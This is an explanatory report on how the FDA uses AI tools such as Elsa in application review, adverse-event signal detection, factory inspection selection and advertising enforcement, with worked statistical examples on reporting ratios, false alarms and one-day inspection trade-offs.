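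She also needs to check some of the 59 matches. If three of them were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have about a 72% chance of including at least one. Sampling will not reveal a statement that the agent failed to extract, perhaps because the summary spelled out "nine patients" or showed the count in an image. To find missing statements, she has to compare the list of 62 statements with the summary.

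The largest gap is that the agent was told to check only what the summary contains. If the company left 12 patients with abnormal liver tests out of the summary, every statement in it could still match the tables. The reviewer also has to ask the agent to look for results in the tables that are missing from the summary. Even then, a query for fainting may miss a patient whose doctor recorded "loss of consciousness".

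### Questions to the sponsor and "review validation"

When reviewers find a gap or a contradiction, they send the company an information request. FDA officials have described drafting as one of Elsa's uses, but they have not given information requests as an example. Skadden notes that the officials have publicly denied using AI for external communications, yet acknowledged at the May conference that they use it in connection with letters about drug promotion. The denial does not rule out the use of Elsa for information requests, because an employee might start from its draft without regarding the final letter as AI-written.

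A mistaken question can create weeks of work for a sponsor in the middle of a review. Skadden advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing, which could expose contradictions that the FDA's tools might flag. Fakhouri would like the agency to explain how it uses AI, so that companies can add data labels that help both the reviewer and the software. She told BioPharma Dive that the agency still lacks this transparency.

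The FDA included "review validation" in its December 2025 list of tasks for agents without defining it. The term most naturally means checking the reviewer's own draft before a director signs it. An agent could compare each figure in the draft with the application and confirm that every cited study exists and supports the sentence that cites it. The FDA may instead have meant checking the sponsor's analyses, or comparing AI output with finished reviews, as in the pediatric pilot. EMA uses a similarly broad category, "validation and quality assurance".

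If the first reading is right, the risk depends on whether the agent's check adds to a colleague's review or replaces it. An extra check can catch mistakes at little risk. Replacing the colleague is riskier, especially when Elsa also helped write the draft, because the same model may misread an ambiguous table the same way twice, and the error would then pass validation.

### What the inventory and the agent challenge reveal

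Federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, which should be the best record of what the FDA has put into service. The entries from before the agentic rollout describe narrow tools. For example, the 2024 HHS inventory includes two FDA entries whose titles don't suggest an agent. One was a project, still in acquisition or development, to build automation tools and a data warehouse for bioequivalence assessments, which test whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active ingredient to the body as the original. The other, already in operation, concerned the facilities named in drug master files, which are confidential files that suppliers submit so that the FDA can review an ingredient without the supplier disclosing its methods to the drug maker.

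The inventory for fiscal year 2025 is much larger, with around 450 uses across the department, according to The Pharma Letter's *US health agency ramps up AI use as transparency gaps persist* (2026). Fierce Biotech, citing the Bipartisan Policy Center, reports that 42% of the FDA's uses were deployed, 12% were pilots and 13% were not yet deployed. These shares add up to 67%, so the stage of the remaining third is unclear and the 42% is not a reliable measure of routine use.

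FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* found several "agentic" entries in HHS's new AI inventory, but the examples it names come from parts of HHS other than the FDA. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was piloting OpenAI's Deep Research tool to process large volumes of research, and two other agencies were preparing agents for public-records requests and ethics questions. The FDA's agents may be missing because the agency released them only in December 2025, and HHS had posted the inventory by late January. FedScoop also found many blank fields and no identifying codes for the entries. Without the codes, outsiders can't easily follow a tool from pilot to routine use.

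The Agentic AI Challenge could have filled this gap. The FDA planned for staff to demonstrate their agents at its Scientific Computing Day in January 2026, but it does not appear to have published the entries, the winners or any test results. When the FDA announced custom agents in May 2026, it did not mention the challenge. Some prototypes may have become everyday tools, but no public evidence shows this.

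### The time-saving claims

Officials have made three claims about speed. In the FDA's announcement of the 2025 reviewer pilot, Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug center's Office of Drug Evaluation Sciences, said AI had cut "scientific review tasks" from three days to minutes, but he didn't specify which tasks. Makary said that in one pilot AI did in six minutes what would normally take a reviewer two to three days. He may have meant the same pilot, though Hogan Lovells quotes him while discussing summaries of large dossiers. The Decoder reports that AI cut administrative tasks in early pilots from ten days to 20 minutes.

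The FDA did not publish a study design, a sample size or an error rate with its announcement of the reviewer pilot. RAPS noted that the agency did not specify the types of products or tasks involved, and BioSpace's *Amid Layoffs, Delays, FDA Turns to AI for Speedy Reviews* also pointed out the lack of details. The accounts of the other two claims also lack a study design, a sample size and an error rate. Liu's experience may well be real, since a model can summarise a long document in minutes and doing it by hand may take days. But the people who picked these examples were promoting the program and had no reason to pick a task where the tool failed.

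The claims also concern individual tasks, though they are easy to misread as covering whole reviews. A task that falls from three eight-hour days to six minutes becomes 240 times faster. But FDA officials estimated that staff had spent about half their time gathering information. If AI eliminated that half and left the rest unchanged, the same work would still take half as long as before. The six minutes also probably exclude the time a reviewer needs to check the output.

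A useful trial would give comparable tasks to reviewers with and without the tool, and time them until they were ready to sign the result. Independent experts would count the errors in both groups' results. The pediatric pilot already has staff working in parallel with the normal review, so the FDA could measure time and errors there with little extra effort.

### Watching trials in real time

In April 2026 the FDA announced a pilot that gives it a direct data feed from trials that are still running. Normally, a company analyzes a trial after it ends and then submits the documents. Makary said that regulators would see in the cloud when a patient developed a fever or a tumor shrank. AstraZeneca and Amgen are the first partners, and the FDA has asked the public for further proposals on using AI in trials.

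The role of AI in the pilot is unclear. The Decoder reports that the feed arrives "through AI and cloud infrastructure", but secure transfer of data in a standard format does not require a language model. AI might help convert doctors' notes into that format, flag unusual patterns or summarize new events for a reviewer. The Decoder does not specify which of these the FDA is testing, and its account does not indicate that an agent monitors the trials by itself.

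At the pilot's launch, before it could have produced results, Walsh estimated that the approach could cut total trial duration by 20 to 40%. Makary said that paperwork and administration take up about 45% of the time between the first clinical phase and the submission. If both meant roughly the same period, the pilot would have to eliminate between almost half and nearly nine-tenths of that administrative time, because it would not shorten the months needed to see whether patients benefit.

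With earlier access to data, the FDA could react to a dangerous side effect before more patients receive the drug. But if someone tests the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive for a drug with no effect rises to about 14%. Trial statisticians therefore fix the number of interim analyses in advance and apply stricter thresholds, and an independent committee, not the company's staff, normally sees the unblinded results. A continuous feed to the regulator needs similar rules on who may see which patients received the drug, and on when a promising early result may influence a decision.

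## Post-market surveillance: finding safety signals in reports

If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. The FDA therefore relies on adverse-event reports, and it processed about 6 million a year before it reorganized its databases in 2026. Staff have long used statistics to decide which reports to read first. Language models can also process the free-text descriptions of what happened to the patient.

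### The FDA's reporting systems

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it intends to replace seven older databases. According to Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), in *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction*, AEMS is the old drug database under a new name, with more types of report in it. The three main medical databases are at different stages of the move:

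| Products | Older database | Relation to AEMS |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and most biological products | FAERS (FDA Adverse Event Reporting System) | Became AEMS in March 2026 |
| Vaccines | VAERS (Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System) | Still collects reports, which AEMS also displays |
| Medical devices | MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) | Move planned for the end of May 2026, still described as future in late July |

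The FDA runs VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The VAERS website and reporting rules have not changed, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. The status of device reports is uncertain because the FDA's *MDR Data Files* page still described the MAUDE move as upcoming two months after the planned date. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year, and the number of device records it adds annually more than tripled between 2015 and 2025.

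The old systems cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA expects AEMS to save $120 million over five years, about two-thirds of what the old systems would have cost in that time. The agency publishes reports in AEMS as they arrive instead of every quarter.

The FDA mentions two uses of AI in its description of AEMS: digitization and the redaction of identifying details before publication. The agency also expects AI to speed up data entry, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). If software misreads a drug's name on a scanned form, every later analysis counts the report against the wrong drug. Morgan Lewis warns companies that the FDA's new methods of turning reports into database entries may affect what the database shows.

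### From a report to a regulatory action

If a pharmacist tells a drug company that a patient on its new migraine drug has liver failure, the company sends the FDA a case report in an international format called E2B. The format has fixed fields for the patient, the drugs and the event, and a free-text narrative. Since 1 October 2026 the FDA has required the newest version of E2B for case reports that companies send through its electronic gateway.

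A patient's doctor may report a case that someone else has also reported, so staff and software look for duplicates by comparing details such as age, sex, dates and products. For devices, the FDA creates a separate record for each source. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all report one event, the database contains four records of it. Staff and software can also merge reports of separate cases by mistake, since two patients of the same age may have had the same reaction in the same week.

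The next step is coding. Reporters write "yellow eyes", "jaundice" or "liver shut down", so the FDA uses standard terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) to let a computer count similar events together. The choice of term matters because a search for liver failure alone will miss a case coded as jaundice.

Staff then screen the counts for unusual combinations of drug and event, and read the individual cases behind them. They enter any potential signal in the drug or biologics center's tracking system. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency publishes a list of new potential signals every quarter, as a 2007 law requires, and evaluates each one. When a drug appears on the list, the FDA is investigating it but has not yet concluded that it causes the harm.

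After the evaluation, the FDA may decide that no action is necessary. It may instead change the label, gather more data, or require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a safety program that can, for example, make patients take regular blood tests. In the most serious cases, marketing is suspended or the product is withdrawn.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The classical screening statistic is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It measures whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs. Suppose the database contains these reports:

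| | Reports with liver failure | Reports without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 400 | d = 99,600 | 100,000 |

The ratio is:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/1,000) / (400/100,000) = 0.02 / 0.004 = 5

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports on the migraine drug and 0.4% of the reports on other drugs, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.2 to 7.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A drug with only 50 reports, one of them of liver failure, would also have a PRR of 5, but chance would be much harder to exclude. A common rule for identifying signals therefore requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a minimum value on a test of statistical significance.

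Nobody can calculate a drug's risk from the database, because it does not count the people who took the drug without reporting a problem. A PRR of 5 therefore does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* cites an estimate that people report only about 10% of adverse events. The public AEMS dashboard does not calculate ratios such as the PRR, so outsiders have to remove duplicate reports and do the calculation themselves.

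Small changes in reporting can make a large difference:

- If ten of the 20 liver reports are duplicates, the PRR falls to about 2.5.
- If a news story prompts 40 more reports of liver failure, it rises to about 14.
- If patients instead send 4,000 reports that the drug causes nausea, liver failure falls to 0.4% of the drug's reports and the PRR falls to 1. The signal disappears even though all 20 liver cases are still in the database.

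Policy can also change how often doctors report side effects. In October 2026, HHS announced a plan that includes an updated vaccine-injury monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). The payments may bring in real cases that would otherwise go unreported. They would also make later counts hard to compare with earlier ones, because a rise could come from the payments rather than the vaccines.

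Missing data also make safety signals harder to find. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a study in the medical journal BMJ of reports to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. More than a million of them were late or had missing or invalid dates. Analysts need those dates to spot a sudden rise in failures, and AI cannot recover a date that nobody recorded. Filling the gap with a model's plausible guess would make the data worse, because analysts could no longer see that the date was missing.

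### What a language model can take over

Conventional machine learning was probably the first form of AI used in this work. In its 2024 inventory, HHS listed an FDA machine-learning tool for detecting excess safety signals as in operation. It also listed two tools still in development, the Information Visualization Platform, which supports the analysis of adverse-event reports, and a tool that would use a language model on VAERS reports.

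A language model is most obviously useful for reading narratives. Suppose one of the 20 reports describes a woman who started the migraine drug on 3 March and an antibiotic on 10 March, and whose skin turned yellow on 20 March. She recovered after her doctors stopped both drugs. The model can turn this narrative and the other 19 into timelines, which makes the cases easier for the reviewer to compare. But it may leave out the antibiotic, or record "no history of hepatitis" as a history of hepatitis. The reviewer can check 20 timelines against the narratives in an afternoon, but she would not have time to check 20,000.

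Judging whether the drug could have caused the harm is harder. The reviewer asks whether the timing fits, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, whether the problem returned on restarting it, and what else might explain the harm. In this case the recovery does little to show which drug was responsible, because the doctors stopped both at once and some antibiotics can damage the liver. A model can list these facts reliably and still draw a bad conclusion from them. For example, it might answer "probably related to the migraine drug", although the narrative gives no more reason to suspect that drug than the antibiotic.

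Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events* reports that Robert Ball, an FDA drug-safety official, considered AI not yet ready to replace people in assessing individual cases, because judging cause still required human expertise. He said this as the FDA introduced a program of meetings on new safety technology, which began in 2024, so his view predates the current models. It was also an expert's judgment, not a test result. But the example is difficult because of the evidence, and a better model would have to work from the same narrative.

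AI could also help search the medical literature, where doctors publish accounts of unusual reactions. A model can screen thousands of abstracts for these accounts. An agent could go further by reading a promising article, extracting the patient's details and searching AEMS for similar cases. It would then need to check whether the published patient is already in the database, so that the article and the report aren't mistaken for two independent cases.

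The last candidate is the draft signal summary, which the assessor reads before deciding what to do. Elsa has been able to summarize adverse-event reports since its launch. For the migraine drug, a good draft would give the number of cases left after removing duplicates, how long each patient took to fall ill, the other possible causes and the current label wording. It would also list the cases the model excluded, with reasons, because otherwise the assessor would see only the cases that fit the conclusion.

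An agent could in principle carry out the whole sequence from the query to the draft, and the FDA's December 2025 list of tasks for agents includes post-market surveillance. But the agency has not described a specific agent that does this in routine use. Hogan Lovells goes further, describing models that can scan adverse-event reports, literature and patient data to find problems earlier. The firm gives no measurements and does not make clear which of these models staff already use. It adds that the device center uses adverse-event data to choose inspection sites.

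The VAERS project is the best-documented plan for a language model. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses* describes a tool that would let reviewers make ad hoc queries and get customized results. The department's 2025 inventory lists a more ambitious tool, which would find patterns in VAERS data and generate hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (2026). HHS had not deployed it at the time. If the two entries describe the same project, its purpose has expanded considerably.

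According to the article, which Wired originally published, experts worried that the tool would serve Health Secretary Kennedy's anti-vaccine agenda. There is also a technical concern, because a model told to propose harms will almost always propose some, whether or not the data contain a real one. Analysts who test 1,000 combinations of vaccine and event at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 50 false alarms even if no vaccine causes any of the events. A hypothesis from VAERS is useful only if someone tests it on other data, and it would help to record every hypothesis the tool produced, including those that failed.

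### Why rare events make checking costly

Here, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of important reports that a model flags, and specificity is the share of unimportant reports that it does not flag.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a real tool. Suppose the FDA receives one million reports, 1,000 of which matter, and uses a model with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity:

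| | Reports that matter | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |

The model flags 950 of the 1,000 important reports and 2% of the other 999,000, which is 19,980 reports. Its precision, the share of flagged reports that are important, is 950/20,930, or about 4.5%. Staff have to read about 22 flagged reports to find an important one. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged reports would take almost 3,500 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year.

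This is still far less work than reading a million reports, but a reviewer who has just dismissed 21 false alarms may dismiss the next report too quickly. If a stricter threshold lowered sensitivity to 80% and raised specificity to 99.8%, the model would produce only 1,998 false alarms, but it would miss 200 important reports instead of 50.

If staff read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged reports, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the 50 that the model missed. How much these misses matter depends on which reports they are. If the model misses one of the 20 liver cases at random, the PRR falls only from 5 to about 4.75. But if it regularly fails to recognize an unusual description of one reaction, all 50 missed reports could concern the same harm, and the signal would never appear.

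A study can make such a model look more precise than it would be in real use. Researchers often test on a sample in which half the reports are important, because labeling a million reports by hand would cost too much. On 500 important and 500 unimportant reports, the same model would flag 475 correctly and 10 wrongly, for a precision of 98%. In real use, its precision would still be 4.5%. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The model classifies 98% of the million reports correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

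A useful test of a safety model would use reports in the order they arrived, including duplicates and bad scans, and have experts label them without seeing the model's output. It would measure sensitivity and precision separately for serious harms and check whether the missed cases share a cause. The FDA's public descriptions of AEMS include no such figures. EMA's good scores for Scientific Explorer don't show how well a safety model would perform, because that tool extracts facts that appear in many scientific-advice letters, while a safety model may have to find one report in a thousand.

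### European work on new methods

In the European Union, EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) assesses safety signals for human medicines. A group under the committee, SMART Methods, examines new techniques for this work, including AI. It is also exploring the use of large language models with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the World Health Organization's global database of adverse-reaction reports.

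In February, EMA (2026) presented industry associations with seven emerging uses of AI in the European network's signal work. Two involve searching the literature for individual cases and for new signals. Three others would sort serious reports by urgency, extract data on adverse reactions, and help experts decide whether a case meets the definition of a particular harm. A sixth would detect and validate drug reactions in real-world data such as health records. The seventh is a knowledge base of earlier signal reviews, which would let assessors see how colleagues handled similar problems.

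The knowledge base seems the safest of these, since the assessor can read the earlier review. Sorting by urgency is riskier because a serious report wrongly marked as less urgent may wait for weeks. EMA's summary of the meeting does not include test results for any of the seven or show which ones staff already use. In its report on AI in 2025, EMA also listed literature screening and the triage of safety reports among the uses of tools in the network's new catalogue, so EMA or at least some national authorities have software for these tasks. The public report does not name the tools.

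EMA and the FDA share experience in a working group, or "cluster", on AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines' safety. Japan's regulator and Health Canada take part as observers. EMA also contributed to a 2025 report on the subject by an expert group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, and it plans to write question-and-answer guidance with PRAC. A shared set of test reports would be valuable because regulators could compare their models on the same cases, but the published accounts of the cluster do not mention one.

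### The new safety council for biological products

On 19 November 2026 the FDA established a safety council in its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) to assess signals for vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. The council can recommend label changes, risk-management programs, further studies and withdrawals, but the center's director makes the decision, according to Akin's *FDA Creates CBER Safety Council* (2026).

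The council replaces an internal working group and reports directly to the director. Boursorama's *La FDA met en place un conseil chargé de l'évaluation post-commercialisation* reports that this separates safety assessments from the offices that approve the products. The argument for the separation is that people who approved a product may be slow to accept that it causes harm. But according to the law firm Akin, the reviewers who approved the product also know its benefits and risks best. The firm thinks the council may raise signals faster but could send mixed messages or apply inconsistent standards if the offices do not coordinate.

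The council will work with VAERS and with two sources that can be used to check signals found there. The FDA's Sentinel System and the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink use insurance or medical records, which also cover people who had no problem after treatment, so analysts can estimate how often a harm occurs in vaccinated people and compare that rate with the rate in a suitable control group. A suspicious cluster that an AI tool finds in VAERS is a reason to run this comparison but cannot replace it.

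Akin's account mentions no role for AI in the council, and the FDA had not published the members, charter or operating procedures when the council launched. Those procedures will matter if staff use Elsa to prepare the council's papers, because the council and the product office could both rely on an Elsa summary and overlook the same omitted cases, despite their separate reporting lines. The council could reduce this risk by requiring the original search and the list of excluded reports, and by having a person read the most serious cases.

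## Inspections and enforcement: choosing sites and preparing cases

Some adverse-event reports point to a badly made batch rather than to the drug itself. The FDA forwards these to the drug center's Office of Quality Surveillance, which uses them to help choose factories for inspection. The FDA (2026) counted more than 17,000 inspections across all the products it regulates in fiscal year 2025. It expects the number of facilities to keep growing while its inspection resources stay limited.

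### Who decides at each step

The drug center shares the work with the Office of Inspections and Investigations (OII), which employs the investigators. Their agreement, ConOps 2.0 (for "concept of operations"), took effect on 21 October 2026 and replaced the 2017 version. Akin's *ConOps 2.0* (2026) explains that the drug center decides what needs evaluation and makes the final regulatory determinations. The agreement covers routine surveillance inspections, inspections before and after a drug's approval, and "for-cause" inspections, which respond to a specific problem.

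| Step | Who decides | What AI could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing factories for routine visits | Office of Quality Surveillance, in the drug center | A ranking by risk |
| Deciding whether a new application needs an inspection | Office of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Assessment, in the drug center | A summary of the factory's history |
| Inspecting and listing violations | OII investigators | Questions and records to request |
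| Final classification of the inspection | Drug center | A comparison with earlier cases |
| Warning letter or other action | Drug center | A draft |

Officials have confirmed only some of these uses of AI. The FDA's new Inspectional Affairs Council coordinates inspection technology and shared data across the agency, but has no say in individual inspections or enforcement actions under its charter, which took effect on 6 May (FDA, 2026).

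### Ranking factories by risk

FDA's drug center has ranked factories by risk since fiscal year 2005, long before it had language models. *Understanding CDER’s Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023), a policy manual last edited in August 2025, describes how the model scores each factory on factors such as the time since its last inspection, its compliance record, the record of its country or region, recalls, the number of patients exposed and the type of product. Some factors rest on data and others on expert judgment. The manual does not list the weights or mention AI, and a weighted score does not require machine learning.

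Staff then remove factories from the list if they received the worst classification at their last inspection, because enforcement staff decide when to go back to those. They also add every factory that has never had a routine inspection, whatever its score. If OII asks to drop a factory because it has closed, the Office of Quality Surveillance must first confirm the closure.

Elsa's role in this process is unclear. When the FDA launched Elsa in June 2025, it said it was already using the tool to identify high-priority inspection targets, according to King & Spalding's *FDA's New Oversight Tool* (2026). A language model is a poor choice for calculating the score because, unlike a formula, it can give different results for the same data. It would be more useful for extracting facts for the formula from complaints and old inspection reports.

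ConOps 2.0 does not cover devices. Since 2 February 2026 the FDA has inspected device makers under a separate program, which FDA's *QMSR* announced.

### Before and during the visit

Before a routine drug inspection, the Office of Quality Surveillance may prepare a "Site Dossier" on request. According to Akin, the dossier can include past inspections, recalls, shortages, complaints, defect reports, foreign regulators' findings and a list of the drugs made at the site. An agent with access to the right databases could assemble most of this. But if the factory has changed its name and the agent searches only for the new one, the dossier will omit recalls recorded under the old name, and the investigator may assume the site has a clean record.

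At the factory, investigators present a notice of inspection, tour the site, read records and interview staff. *FDA's One-Day Inspection Pilot* (Mondaq, 2026) lists the six systems they may examine: quality, production, facilities and equipment, laboratory controls, materials, and packaging and labeling.

David Elder, a consultant, describes how Elsa could help FDA investigators in Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*. They would combine a company's logs of complaints, failures and changes with the FDA's own data, and query them repeatedly. For example, the failure log might list operator error as the cause of eleven bad batches, while the change log shows a new filter supplier the week before the first one. Elder stresses that such an output is a signal to investigate, not a violation. The investigator would still have to examine the filters and batch records,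 because the timing could be a coincidence. Elder writes that the FDA has begun to use AI before and during certain inspections, but most of his detailed account describes what he expects to happen.

FDA officials were more cautious at the May 2026 conference, where Musser, the food research official, said that an inspection driven entirely by AI was theoretical. Skadden reports that he also outlined ways to analyze data before and after an inspection to find patterns that people might miss. He gave the example of a food program pilot that looks for signs of adulteration and fraud in shrimp.

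The law also limits how far software could replace inspection visits. AI could do the most in a remote assessment, where staff review a company's records. But remote assessments do not satisfy the legal requirement to inspect drug factories, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026). Inspection reports from trusted foreign authorities, such as those of the EU, Switzerland and the UK, can satisfy the requirement.

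### From observations to a warning letter

At the end of the visit, investigators list significant problems on a Form 483, which is not a final finding. The FDA then writes an inspection report and assigns one of three classifications: No Action Indicated, Voluntary Action Indicated or Official Action Indicated. Official Action Indicated can lead to a warning letter, a ban on imports, a seizure or a court case.

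According to The FDA Group, a consulting firm, the 2017 agreement gave the inspections office 45 days to finish its report on a routine inspection and propose a classification. The office sent potential Official Action cases to the drug center's Office of Manufacturing Quality, which made the final classification and issued a letter within 90 days of the inspection's end. FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the agreement gives a goal of meeting the 90-day limit in 90% of cases. Akin describes the basic structure as unchanged in ConOps 2.0 but does not mention deadlines.

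Deadlines like these make automatic drafting attractive. A model could match each observation to the regulation it concerns and find earlier letters about similar violations. But it could also slightly change the meaning of an observation. If the investigator wrote that two of 30 batch records lacked a signature, and the draft reads "batch records lacked signatures", the problem sounds much worse. The compliance officer reviewing the case probably never saw the factory, so she has to compare the draft with what the investigator wrote.

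Skadden reports that the FDA has also piloted technology-assisted review of documents for litigation. In this method, lawyers typically mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a conventional machine-learning model, not an agent, ranks the rest.

### The one-day inspection pilot

The clearest case of AI in site selection is a pilot that the FDA (2026) announced on 6 May. Investigators make one-day visits to lower-risk facilities, and can stay longer or widen the inspection if they find something serious. The pilot covers food, biological products, drugs, devices and clinical research. It began in April, and investigators had completed about 46 assessments by the end of the month. Most ended with No Action Indicated, and some took more than a day because investigators made significant observations.

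In its release, the FDA said that it chose facilities by product type, past inspection results and operational characteristics, and did not mention AI. But the same day, Makary told the conference that the visits were for facilities "that our AI is identifying as low risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026). Duane Morris' *Highlights From The Food & Drug Law Institute's Annual Conference 2026* (2026) instead reports that the FDA "will use" AI for this purpose. It is therefore uncertain whether AI helped to choose the first 46.

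The type of AI is also unknown. Richardson and Snow's *One Day at a Time* (2026) notes that the FDA has not disclosed the tools, the data or the threshold for "low-risk". The law firm King & Spalding suspects that Elsa guides the selection. As of mid-May, the FDA had not released a protocol for the visits, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026). A full drug inspection must cover at least four of the six systems and an abbreviated one at least two, but Richardson and Snow found no such minimum for a one-day visit. Investigators do not have to tell the company that they plan to stay only a day.

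Makary argued that shorter visits let the FDA inspect more facilities and so increase safety across the whole population of sites. Whether this is right depends on which inspections the short visits replace. Suppose a full inspection takes five days and finds 90% of serious problems, while a one-day visit finds 30%. Suppose also that 2% of low-risk sites and 10% of high-risk sites have a serious problem. With 5,000 working days, ignoring travel and extensions, investigators could do one of the following:

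| Use of 5,000 days | Sites visited | Sites with a serious problem | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day visits to low-risk sites | 5,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Full inspections of low-risk sites | 1,000 | 20 | 18 |
| Full inspections of high-risk sites | 1,000 | 100 | 90 |

On these invented figures, Makary is right if the short visits replace full inspections of low-risk sites, but wrong if they take time away from high-risk ones. The short visits also leave 70 bad sites with a recent clean result, which may make the FDA slower to return.

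### Two kinds of error

A model that relies on past inspections can easily misjudge a factory that has changed. For example, a tablet maker might have a clean record but a new owner who dismissed half the quality staff last year. The model rates the factory low-risk, so an investigator spends only a day there. The building is tidy and the few batch records she samples look complete, but the laboratory has been repeating failed tests until they pass. Discovering this might take several days with the laboratory's data, so she misses it and patients keep taking the tablets.

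The opposite error is to rate a good factory high-risk. A well-run plant may get a high score partly because other plants in its country have poor records. Its managers then spend a week answering questions. This does less direct harm to patients, but because the FDA has too few investigators, the days they spend there leave some bad factories unvisited.

The second error, overestimating a site's risk, is easier to detect because the FDA does a full inspection and finds little wrong. One clean inspection doesn't prove the score was mistaken, since a site with a 10% risk should pass nine times out of ten, but staff can check whether the high-risk group as a whole has more violations. When a short visit misses a problem, the FDA records only another clean result.

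The measures the FDA planned for the pilot do not solve this. They include the length of inspections, the share that investigators extend and the usefulness of the findings. A low rate of extensions could mean that the AI chose good sites, or that investigators could not spot the bad ones in one day. The first 46 results are weak evidence for the same reason. If 90% of eligible sites would pass, about 41 of 46 chosen at random would pass.

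### How past findings can distort the next choice

The FDA plans to use the findings from one-day visits to improve its risk models. Richardson and Snow conclude that the AI "gets smarter with every visit", but this is true only if the visits give an accurate picture of the sites.

Suppose two regions each have 100 factories, ten of which have serious problems. The model initially gives region A a slightly higher risk score, so investigators do full inspections of 50 factories there and make one-day visits to 50 in region B. Each group contains five bad factories. The full inspections find four of them and the short visits find two. The recorded violation rate is 8% in A and 4% in B, although the regions are identical. If the FDA feeds these rates into the model without adjusting for the length of the visit, B will look safer and get even more short visits.

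The drug center's existing model has some protection against this. A factory's score includes the time since its last inspection, as well as evidence that doesn't depend on the FDA's own visits, such as recalls, defect reports and inspections by foreign regulators. But a low-ranked factory may still wait a long time. RAPS reports that an FDA official said the agency had been unable to make surveillance visits every two years because it was focusing on risk-based inspections.

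The FDA could measure the error directly by choosing 100 sites at random from those the model rated low-risk and inspecting them fully. If three had serious problems, the estimated rate in the low-risk group would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. To learn what one-day visits miss, the agency could take a random sample of those that found no problems and send a second team soon afterward to do a full inspection.

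The FDA could also assign low-risk sites at random to a short or a full inspection and compare the results. If full inspections found serious problems at 6% of sites and short ones at 3%, it would need about 750 sites in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than 46, but less than a tenth of the inspections it does in a year. To find out whether the scores are right, the FDA would have to give some good factories a full inspection that their scores did not justify.

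The FDA planned to continue the pilot through fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, but does not appear to have published an evaluation. Arnold & Porter report that the agency promised in October to publish more Form 483s and inspection reports, and that it posted a batch of the forms on 26 October. These records cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because the FDA chooses which to release and withholds those from open cases, and because a visit that missed every problem would not produce a Form 483.

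### Drug advertising and the conflicting statements

The FDA can act against misleading advertising without visiting a factory. Companies submit their prescription-drug advertisements with Form 2253 when they first use them, and the agency compares the claims with the approved label. It can send a warning letter for a serious violation or an "untitled letter" for a lesser one.

Much of this evidence is text, so a language model could do a large part of the first reading. It could transcribe a television advertisement, extract the claim that a drug "works from day one" and flag the conflict with a label that describes a benefit only after 12 weeks. It would have more trouble judging whether loud music and cheerful pictures distract viewers from the spoken list of risks, so a reviewer has to watch the advertisement to decide that.

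At the May conference, officials acknowledged using AI in connection with both kinds of letter, but it is unclear from Skadden's account of their remarks whether the AI screens advertisements, analyzes the claims or drafts the letters. The firm advises companies to consider what the agency's AI tools may find in advertisements submitted on Form 2253.

This is hard to reconcile with the officials' public denial, which according to Skadden covered both enforcement and external communications, because a warning letter is both. The statements are compatible if AI only finds suspicious advertisements and people do the rest, though finding them is arguably part of enforcement too. If AI drafts any of the letters' text, the denial was either wrong or out of date by May. Officials may also have meant "external communications" narrowly, because they told the same conference that AI helps to redact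 records for public release, with a reported accuracy of 98%.

Tiffany Branch, who directs the FDA's Office of Management and Enterprise Services, confirmed at the conference that AI introduces its own bias into enforcement communications, as human reviewers do. Skadden expects that a person in charge can correct some of this bias but not all. One likely source is the choice of examples used to build a tool. A screening tool built from past warning letters will be best at finding advertisements similar to those the FDA has already objected to, and may miss a company that misleads patients in a new way. The FDA could test for this by having reviewers read a random sample of the advertisements the tool did not flag.

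## How AI agents go wrong in regulatory work

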